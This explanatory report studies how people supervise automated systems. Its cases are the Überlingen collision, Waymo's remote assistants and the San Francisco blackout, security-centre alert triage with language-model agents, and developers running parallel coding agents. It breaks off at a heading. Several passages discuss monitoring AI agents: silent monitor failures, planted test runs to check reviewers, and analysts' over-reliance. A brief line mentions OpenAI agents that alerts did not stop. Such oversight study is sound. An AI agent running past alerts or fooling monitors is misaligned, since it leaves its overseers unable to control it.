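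Technicians were also changing the sector layout that night. To do this, they switched off the main telephone system and put the radar display into a fallback mode. The controller agreed to both changes but did not know that the fallback mode would remove the visual conflict alert. The written instructions did not state this explicitly, and neither controller had read them. Two specialists who might have helped were in the room, but nobody had told him why they were there.

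Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. The controller had to work from a second desk with a different radio frequency and a radar picture at a different scale. He tried seven times to telephone the airport, but the backup telephone system had a fault. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at right angles at the same height. Munich had handed over the Tupolev about five minutes before the collision.

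| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 150 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich |
| 128 | Software at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe raises an alert |
| 116 | Karlsruhe starts trying to telephone Zurich |
| 103 | Last moment for a normal descent instruction that would keep the aircraft properly separated |
| 55 | Zurich's main telephone system works again, but nobody tells the controller |
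| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Collision-avoidance devices on board tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible alert sounds once in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, and the controller does not hear |

Karlsruhe's controllers called eleven times without getting through. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of their onboard collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft on the collision course descended. The controller saw the Tupolev start down, thought the problem was solved and turned back to the third aircraft, an Airbus.

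The BFU named the late instruction and the crew's decision to descend against the on-board device's advice as the immediate causes of the collision. It named management's staffing of the night shift and unclear international rules about the devices as underlying causes. It did not conclude that the missing alert caused the collision. In its view, the fallback radar was good enough for safe operation, controllers must be able to work without conflict alerts, and one controller could in general have handled three aircraft.

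Even so, the visual alert would have given the controller almost two more minutes. A second controller might have noticed the conflict, and controllers in Karlsruhe could have warned him if the telephone had worked. A single piece of planned maintenance disabled both the visual alert and the main telephone line, on a shift that routinely left one person alone, so the safeguards were less independent than they looked. The aircraft count would not have revealed the problem, because it measured only the traffic, not the condition of the people and equipment handling it.

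The BFU therefore recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times, and more when it also handles approaches to the regional airports. It also recommended that a controller's workstation show when the conflict alert is unavailable, that the audible alert continue until someone acknowledges it, and that calls switch automatically to the backup telephone line. The equivalent for a fleet of agents would be a monitor that shows when it has failed, and a lower limit on the number of runs whenever a monitor or reviewer is missing.

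### Applying sector limits to agents

A team can borrow the basic method by deciding how many runs its operators can supervise, comparing that limit with the number of tasks in the queue, and holding back the excess. The limit should depend on the kind of work, since ten agents correcting spelling in documentation need far less attention than ten changing a payment system. The handover procedure also transfers well. An operator going off shift should remain responsible for each run still in progress until another named person confirms having taken it over.

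Forecasting workload is harder for agents than for aircraft. An airliner's flight plan gives its route, altitude and timing, and the crew normally keeps to it unless a controller agrees to a change. Agents have no such plan, and a task that looks like ten minutes' work may turn into three hours and forty requests for approval. A team can estimate from the history of similar tasks, as the FAA's software does for flights without a plan, but the estimate will be rougher than one based on a flight plan.

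Agents also have no simple equivalent of the distance between two aircraft. Controllers can check that two flights are safe by using their position, height and direction, which radar and transponders report every few seconds, and all crews follow the same rules. Software can detect the conflict when two agents edit the same file. It is harder to tell whether an agent has misunderstood its instructions, and the agent's own progress report is much weaker evidence than a radar track.

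The number of aircraft also grows slowly, because each one needs an airframe, a crew and a runway. Nothing similar slows the growth of a fleet of agents, and some agents can start others. An operator who only intends to stay below a limit will probably exceed it, so the software that launches runs has to enforce the limit and include agents started by other agents in the count.

Agents are easier to manage than aircraft in one respect, because software can usually pause them within seconds, often with no consequence except a delay. A controller with too much traffic cannot stop aircraft in mid-air, so flow managers have to act an hour or more ahead. Pausing an agent halfway through something like a database migration can do more harm than a delay, so a team that relies on pausing needs to know beforehand where each kind of task can safely stop.

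## Robotaxis that call a person for help

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on each car's software to signal when the car needs human help. A remote assistant then responds and moves on to another car. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, watch every aircraft in their sector, even when nothing is wrong. Waymo's approach saves a great deal of human attention, provided that the software detects when help is needed and the cars don't all need it at once.

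### How a car gets advice

Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describes how its cars ask for help. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to an available assistant with the right certification, sometimes even if the car could confidently continue without help. Some requests only ask the assistant to check whether the car is empty or clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle. The average reply takes seconds, and the car may use or reject it. In most cases, the car resolves the question itself before the reply arrives. A team of senior assistants in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

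Markey put the same questions to six other companies, and some of them described what their assistants see. At Zoox, the assistant sees what the car's software detects and what the car plans to do. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and send the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant uses the car's outside cameras and sensors to decide whether to approve the plan or suggest another path. Checking a plan is quicker than working out the scene unaided, but it also makes automation bias more likely.

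A remote assistant only gives advice, and the car's software keeps driving. A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link, so even a short delay is dangerous. The two roles can overlap. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

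All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, casts doubt on this, citing a case from the National Transportation Safety Board. An assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

A car can also fail to ask for help when it needs it. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the software's confidence was high at those moments, it would not have triggered a request for help. Each car in effect monitors itself, and outsiders don't know how often a car that needs help asks for it.

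### Forty-three cars per assistant

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, half of them in the Philippines, and more than 3,000 cars. That makes about 43 cars per assistant.

Cruise, a competitor that suspended its service in October 2023, had far fewer cars per assistant. It told CNBC the following month that it had averaged one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that a car asked for help every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2% each) and 80% of the time (20 cars at 4% each).

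Waymo's ratio counts cars that are parked, charging or being cleaned, so it overstates how many are on the road for each assistant. It also doesn't measure how often cars request help. Every company refused to give Markey that figure, and Waymo called it a trade secret. Distance is a somewhat better guide to workload. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty. If they had requested help as often per mile as Cruise's cars, each assistant would have received a request every 40 to 55 seconds. Waymo says its request rate per mile has fallen substantially, but without the numbers, outsiders can't tell how much spare time its assistants have.

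The ratio also leaves out most of the people involved. Keeping 70 seats filled around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. Other staff talk to passengers, tow cars and manage incidents. Because the ratio is an average, it also doesn't show what happens on a bad evening.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

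Waymo's January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission gives the sequence of events. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. The cars handle most situations without help, but Waymo had designed them to wait for a reply before crossing these intersections. Some stood at the intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

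829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. SFCTA's account and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and only about half as many cars were in the area.

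The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, the majority of their crossings, but the failures could do serious harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 p.m., met a disabled Waymo car on the way, and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency services about it at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

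The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was the obvious way to find out which stopped cars mattered most, but it became overloaded at the same time as the assistants. There had been a warning in June, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during another emergency and got no effective response.

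Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because suspending rides does not remove cars already blocking an intersection. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers its records incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

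Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff. It declined to say how many cars it has per assistant or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Missy Cummings, who led the drone and missile experiments, thought the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

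In April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, as reported in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A 2024 law already required a hotline with that response time from July 2026, so that requirement was not a reaction to the power cut. According to Automotive Fleet, the rules also require companies to direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message, and set training and licensing standards for remote assistants.

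### When everyone asks at once

Waymo has not published enough to reconstruct its backlog, but an example with invented figures shows how one could form. Suppose 800 cars each send an average of one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Ten assistants would be busy two-thirds of the time. If the requests are independent, about 13 arrive in a typical minute, and the number seldom exceeds by chance the 20 that the assistants can answer. The average wait is less than two seconds by the standard queueing formula.

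Then the power fails in half the city. Now 400 of the 800 cars reach a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving and wait there for a person to answer.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sending requests | 800 | 400 |
| Time between a car's requests, without queues | 60 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Requests a minute, without queues | 13 | 160 |
| Requests ten assistants can answer a minute | 20 | 20 |
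| Average wait for an assistant | under 2 seconds | 17.5 minutes |
| Cars standing still | about 7 | 360 |

Each answer gives a car two minutes of driving. At 20 answers a minute, only 40 of the 400 cars are moving at any moment, and the table leaves out requests from the other half of the city. In the fan-out formula, neglect time has dropped from about an hour to two minutes, so an assistant who could look after 120 cars can now look after five. Doubling the staff would get another 40 cars moving. Keeping all 400 moving would take at least 80 assistants, eight times as many as before.

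The real power cut was milder, because Waymo's cars asked for help at only some of the dark signals. Even so, months of good response times are poor evidence that a team has enough people. When requests are independent, a large shared pool of assistants evens out the busy moments, and the manager can safely raise the number of cars per assistant. That benefit disappears when a common cause makes many cars ask at once. A pool that covers several cities may even spread the delay between them, if cars in Phoenix have to wait behind cars in San Francisco.

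### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is more staff. The company in the example could handle the power cut with 80 assistants, but they would be busy only 8% of the time on an ordinary evening. People on call are cheaper, but they have to start work quickly; in San Francisco, service was suspended less than an hour after the surge. Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

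A company can also limit the number of cars, much as air traffic managers limit the aircraft entering a sector. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers requests to another centre. Limiting the number of cars reduces the number of rides and doesn't help cars that are already stuck.

A group answer lets one person settle the same question for many cars. Waymo's blackout marking works roughly this way, since one entry on a map can replace hundreds of confirmations. But a mistake then affects every car in the region. During the power cut, police officers were directing traffic at some intersections, and a car that proceeds without asking has to understand their hand signals by itself. Waymo's cars had trouble understanding such signals in the incidents that led to the November 2026 recall.

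Some problems can't be solved by giving every car the same instruction. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to move first. An assistant who deals with one car at a time may not see that.

A late answer does less harm if the car can wait somewhere safe. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can pull over when they lose contact with the assistants, but the connection can still be working when an answer is slow, and some cars stayed where they were at the dark signals. It would help if cars parked after waiting a set time for an answer, but this would interrupt trips, and in a crowded city there may be nowhere to park.

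Reducing the number of requests saves money every day, which makes it look like the best remedy, but each request eliminated also removes a check by a person. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by early 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares, so they don't show how far the total fell.

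Fewer requests can leave a company worse prepared for a surge if it cuts staff to match. Waymo expects its request rate to keep falling and says staffing will change accordingly. If ordinary requests in the example fell by half, five assistants would be as busy as the original ten. The power cut would still require 80 assistants, and with five, only 20 of the 400 cars would be moving.

Blackout marking also covers only one common cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

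Since nobody can list every such cause in advance, an alert for a sudden rise in any one kind of request would be more useful than one for dark signals alone. The same goes for AI agents. If an expired password stops 500 of them, the operator should see one problem affecting 500 agents and fix it once, instead of working through 500 separate requests.

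## Security operations centres and the sorting of alerts

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins, routinely treats 500 related alerts as one problem. Unlike a robotaxi that stops and asks for help, an intruder tries to look like an ordinary user, so SOCs depend on rules that flag suspicious activity. Most of the activity they flag is harmless.

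### One alert from rule to closure

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert from the SOC of a large university. A Windows computer had contacted a public website that shows visitors their internet address. A detection rule fired because some password-stealing malware uses such sites to report its victim's location.

An alert like this arrives with little more than a time, some network addresses and the name of the rule. Analysts then add context, a step called enrichment. At the university, they check whether the outside address has a bad reputation, search the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, look up which device had that machine's address at the time, and find the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Two of the researchers worked shifts in the SOC and found that much of the time went to copying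 values between browser tabs and only a small part to judging the alert.

Software then removes duplicates. If the computer contacts the site every ten minutes, the repeats become one alert with a count. Software can also group alerts from different rules into a single incident if they involve the same machine or user. An address lookup, an unfamiliar program and a large upload are each minor, but together they look like a theft. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found that analysts trusted alerts that combined several sources more than those from a single tool. A severity score, typically based on how dangerous the suspected activity is and how important the machine is, helps set the incident's place in the queue.

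A first-level analyst, usually called tier 1, then closes the incident or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. A needless escalation wastes the colleague's time, but a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The senior analyst investigates an escalated incident further and may disconnect the machine or disable an account. SOCs that work for outside customers often lack the authority to do this and can only notify the customer.

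Whoever closes the incident writes a short report with the verdict and the evidence. From time to time the team reviews its closed alerts and adjusts the rules that produced the most noise. The order of the steps varies, and some SOCs remove duplicates before they enrich anything.

### Correct but harmless

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain and in the security industry. The study's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the SOC's alerts were false positives and that analysts still had to look at them. Precision would then be 1%, but the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, could still be tiny.

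The 99% is also one person's estimate, and others differed widely. One survey respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Alert volumes varied too. Nine of the 20 respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some large companies with fewer than 20 analysts received more than 100,000. At that volume, 20 analysts doing nothing else for eight hours would have less than six seconds per alert.

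The researchers asked analysts what they meant by a false positive and found that most were "benign triggers", alerts where the rule had correctly detected what it was written to detect, but the cause was legitimate. One rule detects outdated versions of Java, which many companies run knowingly. Another detects the words "drop table", a database command that attackers try to slip into web forms to delete data. One customer sold a drop table, apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off the alert.

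Studies disagree about how much of a problem false positives are, perhaps partly because people define the term differently. People who count only the tool's mistakes will report far fewer than people who count every alert that needed no action. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with analysts who did not regard false positives as a major problem.

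A more accurate detector does not reduce benign triggers, which are correct alerts about harmless activity. To recognise that the activity is harmless, an analyst needs to know about the business, and often learns this from experience or a colleague. Monitoring AI agents presents the same problem. If an agent reads a file of passwords because its task is to change them, an alert about the read is correct, and a monitor without access to the task will keep raising it.

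### How well anyone has measured alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to alerts among people who have seen too many that needed no action. It comes partly from tiredness and partly from learning. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine operator whose display mixes signs of intrusion with notices about printer software and faults that have been present since installation and will never clear. The operator learns which types of alert are almost always harmless and closes them unread, which is reasonable until an attack produces an alert of one of those types.

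Most evidence for alert fatigue in SOCs is self-reported. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 practitioners agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming and four disagreed. These answers don't show how many more attacks practitioners miss as false alerts increase. Some widely quoted figures, such as the claim that teams cannot deal with 67% of their alerts, come from a survey by a security vendor. They are also weak evidence of fatigue, because leaving low-value alerts unread can be good triage.

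Measuring the effect directly would require knowing which alerts were real attacks, including the ones everybody missed. Hospitals have better data, and Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies that measured slower responses to true alarms. The air traffic controllers who faced more false conflict alerts did not respond worse to true ones, but they were watching the traffic anyway, whereas SOC analysts usually have no view of an attack apart from the alerts.

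### Target, 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
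| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious activity on a Target server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software on that server to send card data out, and a detection system made by FireEye raises urgent alerts |
| 2 December | Attackers install new versions, FireEye raises more alerts, and card data starts leaving the network |
| 12 December | The US Department of Justice informs Target of the breach |
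| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

Target had bought the FireEye system for $1.6 million only months earlier. Alahmadi and colleagues report that Target's monitoring team in Bangalore noticed an alert and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, the alerts came early enough to act before any card data had left the network.

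The alert's name, "malware.binary", was generic, and the Senate staff thought that Target's team could have taken it for another false positive. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. According to two experts cited in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), the vast majority of FireEye's customers had done the same, because the function sometimes deleted legitimate data and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Switching it off was defensible, but it meant that no malware would be removed unless a person responded.

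Alert fatigue is only a plausible explanation here, because the Senate report does not state how many other alerts the team was handling. The failure after escalation is clearer. In air traffic control, a crew calls the next controller, who then takes responsibility for the aircraft. Similarly, if the Bangalore team's ticket had stayed open until a named person in Minneapolis accepted it and recorded a decision, Target would at least have known whether anyone had chosen to ignore the alert. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when alerts did not stop its agents.

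### Language models in triage

Analysts at first used language models mostly for reference. In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts asked about computer commands in about 31% of the questions, usually to find out what a command did, and asked for help with writing in 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. The model had no access to the company's security systems, so it could not investigate an alert itself.

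Banstola and colleagues built an assistant for a university's security operations centre (SOC). When an analyst gives it a ticket number, it does the lookups and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a bad run wastes time but doesn't damage the systems. Over about three months in 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves. They kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%.

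Many of the disagreements came from the assistant's caution. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of these 26 involved the same kind of connection, which students at the university often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this from experience, but the assistant had no tool that could have provided this information.

In seven cases the assistant judged an alert malicious and the analyst judged it harmless. The researchers considered six of these to be judgement calls and one, the alert about the address-lookup site, to be a clear error. That alert contained a link to a known piece of malware as an example of what the rule was meant to catch. In its report, the assistant treated the malware as if it were on the computer.

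The assistant saved its heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, compared with the manual times analysts reported. An earlier study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), found that adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve an incident, though other differences between adopters and non-adopters could have contributed. Neither figure measures accuracy, so both could include time saved by wrongly dismissing a real attack.

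Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured missed attacks. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a known attack, and had language-model agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack. The agents received only the alert and had to decide what to search for. Across five common agent designs, the agents wrongly closed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts.

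Empty searches were a frequent problem. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the agent may simply have looked in the wrong place. Having the agent review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One self-review design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. This is a large improvement on the same data, but the data were unusual because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack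 alerts with no false alarms.

Attacks also caused 18% of the alerts in this test. If they caused only one alert in 1,000 and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the alerts it escalated would come from attacks. However, even if the system misses 40% of the alerts from attacks, a SOC could miss a smaller share of the attacks themselves. One scan of a website can produce dozens of alerts, and if software groups them, an analyst needs to recognise only one.

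Models appear to do better when someone else has selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5, since superseded, was nearly perfect at recognising false positives in two sets of alerts, one of 100 and one of 35. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that the harder part of triage is finding the relevant evidence.

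### Whether analysts still check

At first, the university's analysts checked so much of the assistant's work that it was hardly worth using. They did not trust its written summaries of lookups, and one analyst repeated every query by hand. They used the assistant on three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had it attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, and the analysts used it on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks.

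A screenshot proves that a lookup took place, but not that it was relevant. In the case of the address-lookup site, the assistant looked up the malware from the link, so a screenshot of that page would have been authentic but misleading. The analyst rejected the verdict anyway.

The opposite mistake, calling an attack harmless, would be harder to spot. The assistant called 38 alerts harmless, and analysts did not reclassify any of them as malicious. The study's results don't show whether the assistant missed no attacks or the analysts missed them too, because the analysts saw its work before they decided. Larger datasets have the same weakness. Microsoft's set of one million incidents, described in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), uses verdicts from customers' own analysts as the correct answers, so a model that repeats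 an analyst's mistake is scored as correct.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Over-reliance on the models received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, although the interviewers had supplied the list of five risks. A few practitioners admitted they did not always verify a model's output, and blamed time pressure, fatigue, growing trust, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when they share a decision with a machine. One manager said people skip a review because the tool has worked well so far, and then skip it "again and again". People tend to under-report such lapses, so the real frequency could be higher.

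Most interviewees wanted models to raise an alert when in doubt and leave the final check to people. This would reduce missed attacks, but also bring back the workload the models were supposed to remove.

### What a suppression rule hides

When software merges duplicates or groups alerts into an incident, an analyst can still open the incident and see them all. A suppression rule removes alerts from the queue, usually because they have a known and harmless cause. This can save a lot of work, since a few detection rules often cause most of the noise. In the data used by Tsegai and colleagues, one that fires on successful logins to a mail server produced 433 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

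One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Suppose such backups cause 900 of the 1,000 alerts that a rule raises each month, and each alert takes five minutes to review. Suppressing only the alerts from the backup server would save 75 hours a month and hide only thefts that go through that server, while switching the rule off would save 83 hours but hide every theft it would have caught.

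The team can narrow the exception further, to transfers from that server to its usual destination at the usual time. An intruder then has fewer ways to avoid detection, but the alerts return whenever someone changes the backup schedule. The SOC with the folding-table customer could not switch off its "drop table" rule, because a real attack would contain the same words.

Attackers look for these blind spots. At Target, they disguised their software as a legitimate IT management product and sent the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in daytime traffic.

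A clean record is weaker support for suppression than it seems. If analysts have reviewed 1,000 alerts of one type and found no attack, the true share of attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That figure also assumes the analysts would have recognised an attack, which is doubtful for a type of alert they have learned to dismiss. Giving each suppression rule an owner and an expiry date at least forces someone to reconsider it. Conklin and colleagues propose logging everything the software hides and having people regularly review a sample. Sampling will reveal a badly written rule, but it is unlikely to turn up an attack when attacks are such a small share of alerts.

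### Planting test events

A SOC can learn whether its analysts notice attacks by staging harmless ones and recording what happens. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see. The table gives invented results for a SOC that staged one attack every working day for ten weeks.

| Stage | Test attacks that got this far |
|---|---|
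| Staged | 50 |
| A detection rule raised an alert | 45 |
| The alert reached the queue after grouping and suppression | 41 |
| An analyst opened it | 38 |
| The analyst escalated it | 30 |
| Someone disconnected the affected machine, or was about to when told of the test | 27 |

This SOC stops 54% of the test attacks. More attacks are missed after an analyst has opened the alert than at any other stage, so buying a better detector would not fix the main problem. Analysts escalated 79% of the alerts they opened, but they opened only 38, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 89%.

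Putting ready-made alerts straight into the queue takes less work, but it tests only the people, not the detection rules or the alert suppression. The test also has to continue until somebody acts on the alert, because Target would have passed an exercise that ended when the first analyst escalated it.

Test events lose their value if analysts can recognise them, for example because they always arrive on Monday morning or come from the same machine. They also take up analysts' time, and somebody who knows about the test has to be available to stop the response before it disrupts the business. Even a well-run test shows only how the SOC handles the kinds of attack that the test's designers thought of.

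The same method can show whether analysts still check an AI assistant's work. The team takes an alert from a known attack, gives the analyst a draft report that wrongly labels it harmless, and sees whether the analyst objects. None of the field studies of language models in SOCs did this, so they could report how often analysts agreed with the assistant but not how often they should have disagreed. A team overseeing AI agents could similarly plant the transcript of a run known to be harmful, along with a monitor's verdict that it was fine.

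## Programmers running several coding agents at once

A programmer can lose track of as few as three coding agents. One agent might be adding a page to a website, another fixing a bug on the server and a third writing tests. Each works in its own session, a continuing conversation with the programmer, usually in a separate window. After twenty minutes, the first agent has finished, the second has been waiting fifteen minutes for an answer, and the third keeps running the same failing test. All three windows are full of text, so the programmer has to look through each one to find out which agents need help.

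Even with so few agents, nobody can read everything they write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second, six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Three agents that never paused would together write 19 to 26 times as fast as that adult reads.

### Three sessions at a time

In June 2026, Long and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 researchers and developers there. On average, the interviewees spent 45% of their coding time running several agent sessions at once, 49% running one and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who described handing small, separate fixes to cloud agents across 20 sessions.

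The developers started extra sessions mainly to fill the time while an agent worked alone, which might be ten minutes. These soon used up the free time. One interviewee, who ran five or six agents at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

Switching between sessions is tiring. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes having to recall at every switch where the task started, which approach the agent chose and which earlier decisions limit what it can do now. With four agents, the next interruption comes before the developer has fully recovered from the last. The developer also worries that an agent left unchecked for twenty minutes may be going wrong.

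Osmani's limit is three or four sessions at once, close to the number the interviewees ran. For a two-hour block with three agents, Osmani chooses tasks that each take no more than half an hour to review. Review then takes up to an hour and a half, and with a fourth agent it could fill the whole block. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the limit comes from reviewing the work as much as from keeping track of the agents.

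### Planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging

The interviewees had worked out their own ways of coping. Long and colleagues sort these into five practices, with the acronym PILOT.

Before starting any agents, developers split a large goal into tasks, and often picked one to follow closely and left the others to check later. They gave each agent the relevant files, the constraints and the criteria for success. Nine of the 14 developers kept reusable instructions to avoid writing all this out each time.

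Isolating agents keeps them from overwriting each other's work. Eleven interviewees divided the work so that no two agents would change the same thing. Some used worktrees, which are separate working copies of the same code. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Another ignored the boundaries and sorted out the conflicts later.

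Developers keep logs to make up for what they forget. One interviewee returned to a window and could not remember, or even find, the instructions given there. Seven kept text files of each session's decisions and results, which they read themselves and also gave to the next agent. Developers can end up reading these files instead of the work they describe. One who relied on them to catch up said, "I'm not looking at code."

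To observe their agents, ten of the 14 interviewees arranged their windows so that they could check any session at a glance, although the smaller windows made details easy to miss. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

Developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long, as when a deployment that normally takes two or three minutes was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but developers missed these most often. Many watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

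The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that supports all five practices and runs alongside a developer's usual software. Its planning screen uses a language model to find tasks that would change the same file or depend on each other's results, and suggests which tasks to run together, using three agents by default. The tool also records each session and produces summaries of different lengths.

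Its dashboard has three columns, Done, Running Now and Next, with a row for each agent's window. Each task has a card that shows a one-line summary and the files the agent has touched. The card is blue while the agent works. A language model checks the logs for questions, errors and long inactivity, and if it finds any, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows a one-line explanation. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but it moves to Done only after the developer confirms the result. The dashboard keeps the cards in the order of the plan rather than ranking them by urgency, so if two agents need help, both cards blink and the developer chooses which to help first.

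### More tickets, but no clear gain in control

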